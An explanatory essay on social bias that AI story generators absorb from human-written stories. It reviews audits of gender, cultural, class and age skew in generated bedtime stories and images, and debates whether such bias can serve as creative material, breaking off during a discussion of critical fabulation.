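# Bias that AI story generators take from human stories, and whether it can be put to creative use

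## Story generators, the stories they learn from, and what bias means in a story

A story generator is a program that produces stories from patterns it has learned from data. Most are now large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, and some add pictures to the text. The patterns come largely from stories people wrote, which carry beliefs about how men and women, rich and poor, old and young, or neighbours and foreigners behave. Generated stories repeat these beliefs. Researchers, writers and artists disagree about what to do about this bias, and a few think it can serve as creative material.

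The question matters outside research because families now use these programs. In August 2025, *Create personal illustrated storybooks in the Gemini app* (Yawili, 2025) announced Storybook, a Google feature that turns a short request into a ten-page illustrated book with narration, in more than 45 languages. One sample request is for a story with an elephant as the main character, to teach a seven-year-old boy who loves elephants to be kind to his little brother. Google also suggests uses for adults, such as retelling a career change as a fantasy quest. *AI slop stories are spoiling the childhood* (Sarwar, 2026) described older relatives giving young children personalised storybooks written by AI.

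It is unclear how many families do this. Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) surveyed 1,204 American children aged 9 to 17 in March 2026. Of those who used AI, 75% used it to create things, but that figure combines stories with images, videos, music and apps. A month later, the Chicago hospital Lurie Children's surveyed 1,004 American parents for *AI and Parenting*. About 81% had used AI for parenting tasks, but making stories was not among the five most common uses, which ranged from health information to planning crafts.

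### How a generator learns and writes

Training has two main stages. In the first, pretraining, developers gather a very large collection of text from the web, books and other sources, and software splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of text, the model outputs a probability for every token that could come next. The training program compares those probabilities with the token that actually follows, then adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly to make that token more probable. After a huge number of these adjustments, the model reproduces many kinds of patterns, including spelling, grammar and the fact that wolves in stories threaten pigs. The procedure does not distinguish rules of grammar from authors' habits, such as their choice of pronouns. If "he" follows a talking bear twice as often as "she" does in the collection, a model that predicts well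 will give "he" about twice the probability.

A model that has only been pretrained continues text but does not reliably follow requests, so developers train it further on examples of good answers, people's judgements about which of two answers is better, and safety rules. Because this post-training shifts the probabilities again, it can weaken a pattern from the collection or introduce a new one, such as leaving a character's gender unstated. Outsiders rarely know what a company did at this stage and have to infer it from the output.

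To write a story, the program samples one token according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature T, the program raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to one. Suppose that at temperature 1 a model calls a bear "he" with probability 60%, "she" with 30% and "it" with 10%. At temperature 0.5, the program squares and rescales these probabilities to get roughly 78%, 20% and 2%, so the skew grows even though the model is unchanged. Researchers call a skew amplified when it is larger in the output than in the training data or in comparable human writing, and sampling is one way this could happen. The effect may be small in practice, since Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026), in *Neutrality Bites*, varied the temperature of six models writing animal stories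 and saw no major effect on the characters' gender.

### Where bias can sit in a story

A stereotype is a fixed, simplified belief about what members of a social group are like or do, such as that girls are gentle or that poor people steal. An archetype is a recurring kind of character or plot, such as the villain, the helper or the quest. An archetype may carry a stereotype, as when the villain is a foreigner, but it doesn't have to, because a villain or a person on a quest can belong to any social group.

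Representational harm is the harm done to a group by portraying it in a certain way or leaving it out, as distinct from the harm of denying its members a job or a loan. Toro Isaza, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Are Fairy Tales Fair?*, define social bias as representational harm through stereotypes about groups. By that definition, a portrayal can be harmful even if no reader's beliefs change. They also explicitly assume, as much of this research must, that any substantial numerical difference between two groups in a story indicates bias. This assumption is a value judgement, and someone who thinks a tale about a reckless prince is simply a good tale has no reason to accept it.

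Counting pronouns catches only part of the bias in a story. Escouflaire (2026), in *CroCoSyn*, a collection of generated film synopses, points out that bias can lie in word choice and also in who acts, who gets which role and which conventions a genre repeats. It helps to separate three places where bias can occur: who appears, how the text describes them, and what part they play in the plot, including who takes the blame. The invented story below has an example of each.

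> The river was rising. Tomas, the miller's clever son, rode to the mountain with his uncle and the old captain to beg the river spirit for mercy. His pretty, soft-voiced sister Mira stayed behind to cook. She forgot to bar the gate, and the water came in. Tomas galloped home, dug a channel and saved the village, and the villagers made him headman. Neighbours had seen a ragged pedlar near the gate, so they drove him out.

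Only one of the five human characters is female. Tomas is described as clever, Mira by her looks and voice, and the pedlar only as poor. Tomas rides, digs and wins a reward. Mira cooks, and her only action that affects the plot is a mistake. The pedlar is punished although he does nothing.

An editor could fix any one of these without fixing the others. If the uncle and the captain were women, Mira would still only cook and forget. The flood would still be her fault if the story called her clever. The archetype, a hero who leaves, returns and saves the village, would work just as well if Mira rode to the mountain.

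### The skew in stories people wrote

Counts of who appears in stories go back furthest. The sociologist Janice McCabe and colleagues examined 5,618 American children's books from 1900 to 2000 and found that male characters were central 1.6 times as often as female ones and appeared in titles nearly twice as often. Florida State University's *From Peter Rabbit to Curious George* (2011), a summary of the study, reports that inequality was greatest between 1930 and 1969 and lower in the earlier decades of the century. The imbalance was greater among animal characters than human ones. Of the books in the study recognised by the Caldecott awards, which honour American picture books, only *Have You Seen My Duckling?*, about a mother duck looking for her child, had a female animal at its centre and no male central character.

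Casey, Novick and Lourenco (2021), in *Sixty years of gender representation in children’s books*, extended the count to 2020 with 3,280 books, each with a single protagonist. The gap had narrowed to 1.22 male protagonists for every female one in the last decade and 1.12 in the last five years. The ratio differed widely by author, genre and kind of protagonist.

| Male protagonists per female protagonist | Human | Non-human |
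| --- | --- | --- |
| Books by men | 2.95 | 4.19 |
| Books by women | 0.75 | 2.27 |
| Fiction | 0.95 | 3.09 |
| Non-fiction | 1.73 | 1.00 |

In fiction about people, boys and girls are about equal in number. In fiction about animals, toys and vehicles, males outnumber females three to one, even though authors can give these characters any gender, and women who write such books also favour males. Casey and colleagues suggest that authors now know about the imbalance and correct it in made-up human characters, where that is easiest, but still default to male when they aren't thinking about gender. The count covers books that publishers sell, which may differ from what children read, and it leaves out 2,801 books with several central characters, where girls may be more common.

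*Bears Will Be Boys* (2025), from the data-journalism outlet The Pudding, examines popular books. Information scientist Melanie Walsh and journalists at the outlet read about 300 picture books with humanlike animals, roughly 30 for each decade since 1950 and a further group of older ones. They chose the titles with the most ratings on the book site Goodreads. They took gender from the text alone and ignored bow ties and eyelashes in the pictures. Of more than 800 animal characters, 66.1% were "he" and 31.3% "she". Among species that appeared in at least ten books, only birds, ducks and cats leaned female. More than 90% of frogs and wolves were male, according to the University of Washington's *AI models nearly erase female characters when they write kids stories* (2026).

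Professionals wrote those books and may have chosen their characters' genders deliberately. To see what people write without planning, The Pudding asked more than 1,300 people to finish a story in which an animal announces that it must go to the river. The instructions did not mention gender. No species was female more often than male. Finkley and colleagues, who later compared these stories with generated ones, report masculine pronouns in 39.9% of the human stories and feminine pronouns in 13.4%. People gave the animal no gender in nearly half the stories, so a generator that does the same is doing something human writers also do. The respondents were mostly readers of one website. More of them were women than men, which makes it harder to explain the excess of male animals as men writing about men.

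Even a simple count of mentions can give different results depending on whether it compares individual characters or groups. Ghai (2023), in *Towards Fair and Explainable AI using a Human-Centered AI Approach*, ran a retelling of *Sleeping Beauty* through a tool that charts each character's mentions. The prince had more mentions than the princess the story is about, but the female characters together had slightly more than the male characters.

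There is less evidence here on how stories describe characters, and most of it comes from reviews of earlier work. *Gender Roles in Chinese Children's Picture Books* gathers studies in which illustrators draw female characters as young, slender and pretty, with bows and dresses, and male characters as strong and rugged, in dark, plain clothes. Casey and colleagues cite research in which even female protagonists are more emotional and less active than male ones, a difference that equal numbers of male and female characters would not fix.

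Toro Isaza and colleagues provide the most detailed figures on plot. They ran software over 278 fairy tales to identify each character's gender, the verbs attached to that character, and whether the character did the action or had it done to them. The software found 33,577 events involving male or female characters, and male characters had 69% of them. Because male characters have more events of almost every kind, the researchers compared odds. The odds of cleaning for female characters, for example, are the number of times they clean divided by the number of all their other events. If the ratio of these odds to the same odds for male characters is 1, there is no difference.

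The odds of cleaning were 3.9 times as high for female characters as for male characters, and the odds of cooking were 2.9 times as high. The odds of killing were 6.6 times as high for male characters. Female characters were also far more likely to gain, give or lose something right after cleaning, with a ratio of 12.4, which would fit tales where housework leads to a reward. About a quarter of the event types skewed towards one gender by a statistically significant amount.

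Two results ran against the stereotype. Helping leaned male, because heroes support their mothers or join someone's quest. Defying authority leaned female, with a ratio of 6.7, because daughters set off the plot by disobeying their parents. That ratio rests on only 21 events, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 2.2 to 24.4. Some of the male figures also need caution. The published ratio for being tempted is 8.5, which lies outside its confidence interval of 3.0 to 7.9. The direction of these results is therefore more reliable than their size. *A Moral- and Event- Centric Inspection of Gender Bias in Fairy Tales* (2022) supports the direction, as it also found women consistently weak and men powerful or brutal.

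Nearly all of this concerns gender. Toro Isaza and colleagues leave race, age and class for later work, and most of their tales come from Northern and Western Europe, so the figures do not represent the world's stories. Still, a model could easily learn from these tales, which came from Project Gutenberg, a free online library of mostly out-of-copyright books. Escouflaire describes the text used to train language models as largely web-based and Western-centric, but developers seldom publish a full list of the books it includes.

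### Three views of what to do

One view is that developers should measure and reduce bias in generated stories, since a single model can repeat the same skewed portrayals to a great many readers. Finkley and colleagues, for example, found feminine characters in only 2.2% of the animal stories from six models. Another view is that artists, writers and readers can use the bias as material for criticism or invention. Halperin and Lukin took up this idea in their 2023 work on an anthology of a hundred stories. The third view is that fiction needs villains, prejudice and unflattering characters, and that clumsy correction would narrow the range of stories.

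## The case for reducing bias in generated stories

A parent who asks a chatbot for a bedtime story for a daughter tells it the child's gender, but not whether she likes astronomy, looking after animals or imagining distant worlds. Changing "daughter" to "son" would leave the child's interests just as unknown. *Once Upon a Bias* (Muthukumarana, Godaliyadda and colleagues, 2026) therefore sets the standard that when a request doesn't mention a child's interests, changing the child's gender should not systematically restrict the abilities, activities or roles that appear in the stories.

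Under this standard, a parent who mentions horses should get a story with horses, and any one story may show a girl tending a garden. The standard rules out a pattern across many stories in which girls tend gardens and boys explore caves when nobody asked for either.

Even if girls and boys differ on average in what they enjoy, the average is a poor guide to what one child will like. A program that chooses story content by gender because it knows nothing else about the child puts children who differ from the average at a disadvantage. It can prompt children to enter their interests instead.

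Supporters of reducing bias also point to scale. Human authors have habits too, but a child's bookshelf mixes many authors. A family that relies on one chatbot gets the same habits every night, and so does everyone else who uses that model. Sojib, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Despite her age, Margaret was eager to make a change*, give the example of a request for a story about saving money. Because the request names only a topic, the model fills in who the main character is, how old they are, what goes wrong and who puts it right. Over millions of requests, they argue, these details add up to a portrayal of groups of people.

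Generated stories also reach children with fewer checks than published ones. *Biased Tales* (Rooein, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) notes that a story a parent generates at bedtime skips the judgement that professionals would apply. Ordinary safety filters don't replace that judgement, because a story can stereotype girls, for instance by leaving them at home, without using toxic language. The stories generated for the paper averaged only 0.06 on a toxicity detector that scores text from 0 to 1.

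According to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), post-training can make a model portray a group in only one way, which is particularly harmful to groups that people have long portrayed as one-dimensional. The case for reducing bias is stronger if stories also change what readers believe, but whether they do is a separate empirical question.

### Matched prompts and word lists

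Researchers began testing story generators for gender bias before ChatGPT existed. In *Uncovering Implicit Gender Bias in Narratives through Commonsense Inference*, Huang, Brahman and colleagues (2021) trained the early language model GPT-2 on short everyday stories and had it write 9,796 more. They were looking for bias that a story implies without stating, as when a woman's crying can suggest that women are weak. They removed the main character's name and pronouns, then used software to predict what a reader would infer from each sentence about that character's traits and motives. The traits inferred for women were closer to words for beauty, and those inferred for men were closer to words for intellect. Women's inferred motives tended to concern family and the body, while men's tended to concern money, power and risk.

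A classifier that saw only these inferences guessed the character's gender correctly 68% of the time. But men were the main characters in about 64% of the generated stories with a clear gender, so always guessing "male" would have been right nearly as often if the test stories had the same mix.

In the same year, Lucy and Bamman (2021) tested GPT-3, the much larger successor to GPT-2, in *Gender and Representation Bias in GPT-3 Generated Stories*. They took sentences from 402 contemporary works of fiction, each naming a main character but containing no "he" or "she", and had GPT-3 write five continuations of each. Some sentences led to a story about a man in one continuation and a woman in another, so the researchers could pair stories that had the same opening but differed in the character's gender. The women's stories had more about family and appearance, and the men's had more about politics,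 war and machines.

Lucy and Bamman also found that openings in which the character does something powerful did not reliably lead to more powerful characters. Female characters who began this way were still less powerful, on average, than male characters in general, so a writer who wanted a strong heroine from GPT-3 would have had to do more than describe her doing something powerful in the opening.

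Most current audits use a stricter version of this pairing, called matched prompts. Researchers write one request, change a single detail in it, and generate many stories from each version. Random sampling makes any two stories differ, but a consistent difference across thousands of pairs must come from the changed detail.

Researchers often measure the difference with word lists that psychologists have compiled for agency (acting and achieving) and communion (caring and relating to others). A program counts how many words from each list appear per 1,000 words of story.

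### Daughters and sons in sixteen models

Muthukumarana and colleagues used both tools on a large scale. In each request, they introduced the storyteller, named the country the family comes from, and asked for a bedtime story of 100 to 200 words for a daughter or a son. They combined 16 models from six model families with 35 countries, 12 storytellers (among them parents, grandparents, a nanny and a teacher) and the child's gender, and generated five stories for each combination, or 67,200 in total. After they removed refusals and failed outputs, 62,873 stories remained.

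| Kind of word | Per 1,000 words, daughters | Per 1,000 words, sons | Change for sons |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agency | 32.14 | 34.88 | +8.5% |
| Communion | 49.33 | 46.00 | −6.7% |
| Assertiveness | 16.45 | 19.56 | +18.9% |
| Ability | 21.08 | 23.82 | +13.0% |
| Sociability | 37.77 | 32.31 | −14.4% |
| Morality | 30.67 | 31.20 | +1.7% |
| Family | 4.99 | 4.81 | −3.7% |

The main measure is the log-rate ratio, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the sons' rate to the daughters' rate. Zero means no difference, and a positive number means the words are more common in sons' stories. For agency it is ln(34.88 / 32.14), or about 0.082. Since e^0.082 ≈ 1.085, agency words are about 8.5% more common in sons' stories. For communion it is ln(46.00 / 49.33), or about −0.070, so communion words are roughly 7% less common in sons' stories.

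Because both results are logarithms, subtracting one from the other compares the balance of agency and communion words. The difference is 0.082 − (−0.070) = 0.152, and e^0.152 ≈ 1.16, so sons' stories have about 16% more agency words for every communion word than daughters' stories (about 0.76 compared with 0.65). The researchers' own estimate, which compares only stories that share a model, country and storyteller, is almost the same at 0.151 (95% confidence interval 0.141 to 0.161).

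When the researchers pooled the models' results, sons' stories had more agency words and fewer communion words for all 35 countries and all 12 storytellers. Individually, 15 of the 16 models shifted the balance towards agency for sons, and the shift was statistically significant for 14 of them. The remaining model, which was very small, produced too few usable stories to judge.

The size of the shift varied much more. The combined measure was 0.025 for Mistral 7B, which is indistinguishable from zero, and 0.402 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, where sons' stories had about 49% more agency words per communion word. Similar scores could also come from different word choices. GPT-4.1 used about as many agency words for sons as for daughters but fewer communion words for sons, while Gemma 3 12B used more agency words for sons and about as many communion words for both. A developer trying to correct the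 imbalance would need to know which kind of word was causing it.

The storyteller's gender made little difference to agency and communion, but words for sociability were 11% rarer in sons' stories with a female storyteller and 18% rarer with a male one. The study also found that career words were more than twice as common for sons, but this is weak evidence because the list had only eight words, which appeared 320 times in the whole collection.

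### Whether half a word matters

The stories are short, so these percentages make very little difference in any one of them. Dividing the study's totals by the number of stories gives about 6.0 agency words and 9.2 communion words in a daughter's story, and about 6.5 and 8.6 in a son's. More than 98% of stories had both kinds of words, whether the child was a daughter or a son. Over a year of one story a night, a girl would hear about 2,200 agency words and a boy would hear roughly 190 more.

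An average difference of half a word could mean that every story is slightly biased, or that most pairs of stories are equivalent while a minority differ a lot, with the son crossing the sea and the daughter comforting a star. The average doesn't show which is the case. No parent would notice a difference of half a word, and it would be hard to argue that it restricts anyone, but a minority of very different pairs would be a better reason for concern.

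Three people read 50 matched pairs of stories and judged which story in each pair put more emphasis on agency, communion, ability, work and family. They agreed with one another fairly well. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, they scored between 0.76 and 0.80 for everything except work. The researchers then compared these judgements with the word counts. The rank correlation was 0.67 for communion, but the correlations for agency (0.25), family (0.12) and ability (0.04) were not distinguishable from zero.

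This weakens the agency half of the main result. Sons' stories contain more agency words, but readers do not reliably see more initiative in stories with more of these words. Muthukumarana and colleagues accept this and treat their large-scale figures as differences in vocabulary, which may not reflect what the characters do. The communion result holds up better, so the study's best-supported finding is that sons' stories have a little less warmth, a disadvantage for boys that debates about strong heroines tend to leave out. The three readers were all engineers aged 18 to 25 who spoke Sinhala as a first language, so other readers might see the stories differently.

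Word counts can differ from a reader's impression of a story. If a word list contains "strong", a program counts "Mira was strong" and "Mira leaned on her strong brother" equally. The counts in this study also cover every character in the story, and a story for a daughter may not be about a girl.

The researchers also looked for the cause inside one small model, Llama 3.2 3B. As a model reads a request, it turns each token into a long list of numbers and updates the list in a series of layers. A simple classifier could tell from these numbers whether the story was for a daughter or a son at least 99.75% of the time. To test whether the numbers cause the difference in vocabulary, the researchers took them from a request for a daughter and put them into the matching request for a son, and vice versa. They did this at the last token of the request, at three of the model's 28 layers, and compared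 the results with those of random changes of the same size.

If those numbers controlled the stereotype, sons' stories should have become more like daughters' stories. The swap did not have a reliably different effect from the random change in any of 12 comparisons. The model clearly represents the child's gender, but this experiment found no single place where changing that representation changes the story. It doesn't rule out a cause elsewhere, because the word "daughter" was still in the request and the model could draw on it at every other position.

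### Nationality, class and language

*Biased Tales* examines only how stories describe their protagonists. Rooein and colleagues gave GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mixtral prompts in which a parent states a nationality, ethnicity or religion and asks for a bedtime story for a son, daughter or child. Two people listed the protagonist's attributes in 1,000 of the 5,531 stories, and GPT-4o listed them in the rest. Attributes related to appearance were 55.26% more common when the protagonist was a girl.

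That figure is relative, and physical traits made up only 12.7% of all attributes. They might be about one attribute in ten for boys and one in six or seven for girls. The words most typical of girls were "hair", "gentle", "imaginative" and "loving", while those for boys included "adventurous", "hero" and "brave".

Culture affected the stories much more than gender did. The researchers trained a program to guess details of the request from the story alone, after removing words such as "girl" and "boy". It identified the child's gender 58% of the time, compared with 33% for always choosing the most common answer. It identified the parent's ethnicity 85% of the time, compared with 17%, although characters' names such as Kofi and Ling probably made that easier. Deserts were the setting for 76% of the stories for parents who called themselves Middle Eastern, while 74% of the stories for white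 parents took place somewhere magical. Stories for African American families often mentioned ancestors and heritage, and in general the stories for non-Western children focused on tradition and family far more than those for Western children.

The standard for daughters and sons doesn't fit these cases as well. A parent who mentions being Tajik may well want the story to reflect that, and Tajikistan does have very high mountains, which appear in 99% of its stories. The objection is that the stories contain too little else. A child in Cairo may enjoy a story about the desert, but 61% of the stories for Egyptian families took place in one. Stories for Italian families were the most varied and those for Sri Lankan families the most alike, and the pattern was the same in all three models.

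Generated stories can also get cultural details wrong in ways that only insiders notice. For *TALES* (2025), people from communities across India read 540 generated stories and marked more than 2,900 passages that misrepresented their cultures, an average of more than five per story. The models tended to have the relevant facts but failed to use them when writing a story, so giving them more facts about India might not help much.

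Most of these audits use English. *BIASEDTALES-ML* (Ouyang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) extended *Biased Tales* to eight languages, with 349,920 stories generated by three small models that anyone can download. Native speakers adapted the request for each language. In the two larger models, words about caring and relating were more common in girls' stories in every language. Other patterns varied by model and language. Qwen 3 8B used more words about intellect in boys' stories, with the largest gaps in Arabic and Russian, while Llama 3.1 8B used more words about agency in boys' stories, with the largest gaps in Japanese and Spanish. For the Llama model, the pattern in English was a poor guide to several other languages, so a company that tested and corrected only its English stories could easily miss bias in other languages.

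Ouyang and colleagues also varied social class, which few audits do. In Qwen's stories, the words "market" and "diligent" were typical of working-class families, and "creative" and "garden" of wealthy ones. Diligence is a flattering trait, but the stories associated creativity more with wealthy children.

The smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B, showed almost no gender difference, but a low bias score can simply mean that the stories are dull. The researchers don't give the model credit for its score, because its vocabulary was so limited and its plots so generic that it could barely distinguish one child from another.

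### Who appears when the request names nobody

Bias can also appear when the request doesn't mention a child, as it has in the examples so far, and the model chooses the characters itself. In *Investigating Gender Bias in LLM-Generated Stories via Psychological Stereotypes*, Masoudian, Escobedo and colleagues (2025) generated 148,082 simple children's stories with five models and counted male and female names, pronouns and other gendered words. When the request gave no traits, about 72% of the gendered words in GPT-4o's stories were male (the male share exceeded the female share by 0.43).

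When the prompt asked for a trait that psychologists have linked to stereotypes of women, such as empathy, GPT-4o's gap fell by about 0.21. When it asked for one linked to men, such as assertiveness, the gap rose by about 0.10. Even the stories with a feminine trait were therefore around 61% male by this count. Larger models followed the stereotypes in the psychological literature more closely than smaller ones. Because the method counts words across the whole story, it can't show whether the empathetic character was the woman.

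However, one audit of ChatGPT stories found that women were overrepresented in some typically male jobs as well as in typically female ones. Finkley and colleagues, who describe this one in a review of earlier audits, suggest that the overrepresentation in typically male jobs may reflect a company's efforts to avoid bias.

AI story generators also default to younger adults. Sojib and colleagues generated 594 stories with Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 and Llama 3.1 70B on 22 everyday subjects, such as online banking, making friends and career growth. Each prompt asked for a younger adult, an older adult or "a person". The median age for "a person" was 30. Only 6% of these 198 protagonists were between 40 and 59, and 15 were 60 or over, all of them from Gemini. Just 24% of these stories stated an age, so another language model estimated the rest from clues such as career stage. The median was also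 30 in the stories that stated an age.

AI story generators often leave out characters from racial and sexual minorities. *Laissez-Faire Harms* (2024) examined stories from open-ended requests and found that models left out queer and Indigenous characters most often. Most Native American and Pacific Islander nations were never mentioned. The paper also found familiar types among the characters of colour who did appear, including the perpetual foreigner and the noble savage, as well as white characters in the role of saviour.

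*He’s tinkering in his shed while she cries in the kitchen* (McKenna and Tshuma, 2026) reports on 112 story prompts given to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Copilot. The stories tended to give men plans and ambitions, and women emotions and people to care for. *Insidious by Design* (2026) describes giving ChatGPT only the name of Sioux McKenna, a South African researcher. ChatGPT put her in a New York apartment overlooking Central Park. When McKenna was logged in to her own account, the same request made her a higher education researcher in Makhanda, drinking rooibos tea and thinking about a seminar. These are close readings of a small number of outputs, so they illustrate a pattern but don't measure it. Still, the difference between the two versions of McKenna suggests that a model falls back on some stereotypes when it knows nothing else about a person.

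### Who gets help and who gets an excuse

The ageing study is most useful on plot, which word lists hardly capture. Sojib and colleagues distinguish hostile ageism (resenting older people or treating them as a burden) from benevolent ageism (treating them warmly but assuming they can't manage). Hostile stereotypes of decline and isolation appear in the stories. One widower's home is like a museum, and another man approaches a touchscreen as if it might set off an alarm. But most of the passages the researchers quote are kind in tone. In one, a daughter decides to renovate her father's house and tells him it's for his safety. In another, a refrigerator locks its protein drawer to protect its owner.

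Praise can carry the same assumption. The sentence that gives the study its title, "Despite her age, Margaret was eager to make a change", works as a compliment only if the reader expects older women not to want change. A program that scores text for positive feeling would probably still score it as positive.

A younger character helped the protagonist in 55% of the stories about older adults, while an older character helped in 30% of those about younger adults. Part of this gap is unavoidable because the typical older protagonist was 72, and most of the people a 72-year-old meets are younger. A more revealing difference is that people of the same age helped in roughly 30% of the younger adults' stories but only 8% of the older adults'. The older characters seem to get help from grandchildren more often than from friends.

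A protagonist who needs help can still solve the problem. Younger protagonists resolved the central difficulty in 57% of their stories and older ones in 46%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Almost all of it came from Llama, where the figures were 64% and 33%. The two figures were equal for Gemini and nearly equal for GPT-5. The evidence therefore supports a complaint about how the stories frame help much more than it supports the claim that generators in general make older people helpless. The wording of the requests adds some doubt, because a story "for an older adult" could mean a story for an older reader.

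Pictures can also show the reader who is to blame. *Investigating Social Bias in Narrative Image Generation* (Park, Min and colleagues, 2026) tested image generators on 140 short situations, half in English and half in Korean. Each describes two people and leaves open which of them has a trait or is responsible for what happened. The models drew each situation as a single photo, a storyboard and a four-panel comic, and the researchers recorded whether the image matched the stereotype, reversed it or left the question open. On average, four commercial models matched the stereotype in 25.9% of photos. The rate was 9.6 percentage points higher for storyboards and 18.2 points higher for comics.

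Park and colleagues conclude that telling a story brings out more bias. Their figures also fit a less alarming explanation, which is that a model has to choose who failed when it makes a comic, while a photo can show two people without settling the question. A far smaller share of comics than photos left it open. In the English comics, the published shares imply that the models matched the stereotype about 42% of the time and reversed it about 41% of the time. In the Korean comics, the split was about 46% to 34%. The overall rise therefore mostly shows that comics require a choice, and the choice looks clearly biased only in Korean.

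A close reading of the comics gives a more troubling result. In one situation, either an optometrist or a truck driver fails to help with an event. The comics show the truck driver as confused or incompetent, but give the optometrist a busy schedule or a heavy workload. Under the study's scoring, the optometrist's failure counts as evidence against bias because it reverses the stereotype, even though the optometrist gets an excuse that the truck driver doesn't. Similarly, when a blind person or a female nurse depends on others, the blind person needs practical help with everyday tasks, while the nurse is emotionally vulnerable or relies on a man.

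The researchers found these contrasts by sorting images into themes and don't report how often each occurs. They did see similar treatment of the truck driver in a small video test, where Google's Veo 3.1 added canned laughter after he failed.

This makes reducing bias harder than balancing a cast list. A developer could make optometrists fail as often as truck drivers and still leave the reader thinking better of optometrists. Some of the images already seem to contain attempts at correction, which can be clumsy. According to the caption of one comic, an employer turned a man down "not only because of his facial tattoos". This wording plays down the prejudice without changing the outcome for the man.

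## The case for working with bias

Another objection to correction, besides clumsiness, comes from some designers and researchers who think people can make something new out of a system's bias. They think people lose this chance if removing the bias is the only goal.

Halperin and Lukin (2023), in *Envisioning Narrative Intelligence*, applied this idea to stories. They write that a system trained on human stories will reproduce human biases and may spread harmful prejudice, but that inevitable biases "may be generative when explored critically and creatively". "Generative" here means productive of new ideas. They don't argue for the claim there, but cite a 2022 design paper that presents nine artworks and design experiments. Only one of these, a dating game, tells a story in the usual sense.

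### Bias in cloth

*Slanted Speculations* (Benabdallah, Alexander and colleagues, 2022) begins with the meanings of the word "bias". It can be unfair prejudice or systematic error, and to a tailor it is the diagonal of a woven cloth, at 45 degrees to the lengthwise and crosswise threads. In *The Bias Cut*, Rosner, one of the paper's co-authors, explains that cotton barely stretches along its length and gives slightly more across its width, but is springy along the diagonal. Tailors who cut on the bias use this stretch to make a gown that drapes closely or a strip that finishes a neckline.

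Benabdallah and colleagues suggest that designers treat biased machine learning systems in a similar way. They write that "our capacity to imagine otherwise might also depend on" bias, though they accept that it is tempting to say designers should simply remove it.

The comparison with cutting cloth on the bias is appealing, but it proves little. An unfair belief about people doesn't become useful because English uses the same word for a slant in cloth. A tailor chooses the angle, knows how the cloth will behave and harms nobody by cutting it. But someone who asks a chatbot for a story doesn't choose the prejudices in it and may not notice them, and the people insulted by them may not be present.

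Rosner has a better link between the two. Drawing on technology scholars such as Ruha Benjamin, she describes cultural bias as a vantage point built into software, which affects who sees and who is visible. She also quotes the English scholar Linda Brodkey: "Without a bias, language is only words as cloth is only threads." Bias in this sense is inevitable, because every story has a viewpoint. But a writer can tell a story from a foreman's viewpoint without the prejudice that builders are lazy. Much of the case for working with bias sounds convincing because its supporters switch between bias as viewpoint and bias as prejudice, often within a sentence.

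### Nine projects from a design course

The projects came from On the Bias, a course that Rosner taught with Afroditi Psarra and Gabrielle Benabdallah at the University of Washington in the summer of 2021. In the first exercise, students made a dataset by cutting cloth on the diagonal. One student recorded the sound of each snip and wondered whether such recordings could measure stress. The exercise was meant to show students that people make datasets with particular tools and skills rather than simply finding them.

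Seven people made the nine projects. Three of the projects turned daily habits into physical records: prints from a spoon inked with coffee, incense sticks whose height matched the calories the maker burned each day, and a piece of cut felt for each time the maker unlocked her phone. Another was a manual for growing a bed the way termites build. Three used image generators to work with Philippine weaving patterns, braided Black hairstyles and the bachelors in the dating game. The remaining two, a translator and an altered satellite picture, show most clearly what the approach can do.

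Lacey Jacoby started from an error in Google Translate. The Indonesian word "dia" can mean "he" or "she", but the program translated "Dia seorang president" as "He is president". Jacoby built a prototype that translates English into Japanese and then prompts the user for the details that Japanese politeness depends on, such as the speakers' ages, job titles and relationship. When the prototype displays a revised translation, the user hears a passage from the academic paper that explains the difference, and learns how many assumptions went into the first translation.

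Chariell Glogovac-Smith worked with satellite pictures of land that had belonged to the Gullah people, descendants of West and Central Africans who bought land and built communities in the Carolinas. As property values rose, developers used legal loopholes to take much of it, and resorts and golf courses now stand where the Gullah had farms, churches and graveyards. One resort was encroaching on a historic burial site. Glogovac-Smith used software that separates the objects in a picture to remove the buildings, speedboats and other signs of disturbance around the graves. Although the edited picture is fake, it may lead viewers to ask what the original leaves out.

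Benabdallah and colleagues identify three strategies in the projects:

- **Folds** turn a system back on the maker's own life, or wrap one account inside another. The altered satellite picture wraps a colonial account of the land in a fictional one.
- **Ellipses** leave something out so that people notice the gap, as the translator does with missing context.
- **Knots** tie together matters that people usually keep apart. The incense connects calorie counting with spiritual practice and with the pressure on young women to lose weight.

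These describe finished work more than they explain how to make new work. The ellipsis would be the easiest for a writer to borrow. The writer could leave a character's gender out of a request and see what the generator supplies, much as researchers who audit story generators already do.

Benabdallah and colleagues aim to keep the problem in bias, "not resolving it but rather tilting it", so that people encounter it differently. They say the projects do not redesign AI systems or recommend ways to make them less biased, so it would be unfair to criticize the projects for failing to reduce bias.

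A fairer complaint is that few of the projects deal with biased output. The translator does, but the coffee, incense and felt projects don't involve a machine learning model. In the weaving project, Kathryn Reyes objects to people comparing a traditional Philippine pattern to Western art of the 1960s, and sometimes treating it as an example of it. She used the image generator to draw attention to the weavers, which she could have done whether or not its output was biased. The projects show that people can make thoughtful work about bias in a few weeks, but not that a biased system is better material than a less biased one. The paper includes the makers' reflections but no audience's response.

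The wording also changed between the two papers. Benabdallah and colleagues wrote of "generative ways of engaging with biased systems", which credits the people using the systems. Halperin and Lukin call the biases themselves generative, but only if someone explores them critically. Shortening this further to "bias may be generative" leaves out that person's role.

Jacoby's translator even looks like a repair. It asks for the missing context instead of guessing, as a bedtime-story program could.

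### Critical fabulation

The altered satellite picture resembles a method from the study of slavery. *Venus in Two Acts* (Hartman, 2008) is about two girls who died on the slave ship *Recovery*. In 1792 a jury acquitted its captain, John Kimber, of murdering them. One of the girls, whom the crew called Venus, comes up in the trial only when a lawyer briefly questions the ship's surgeon about her. No autobiographical account survives from any woman who crossed the Atlantic as a captive, so historians depend on the ledgers, logs and court records of the people who bought, sold and killed them.

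Hartman calls her response critical fabulation. The writer rearranges the basic elements of a story from the records and retells events in diverging versions and from disputed points of view. This weakens the authority of the official account and lets the writer imagine what might have happened. A curator in MoMA's *1980–Today* describes the method as storytelling about what could be as well as what was.

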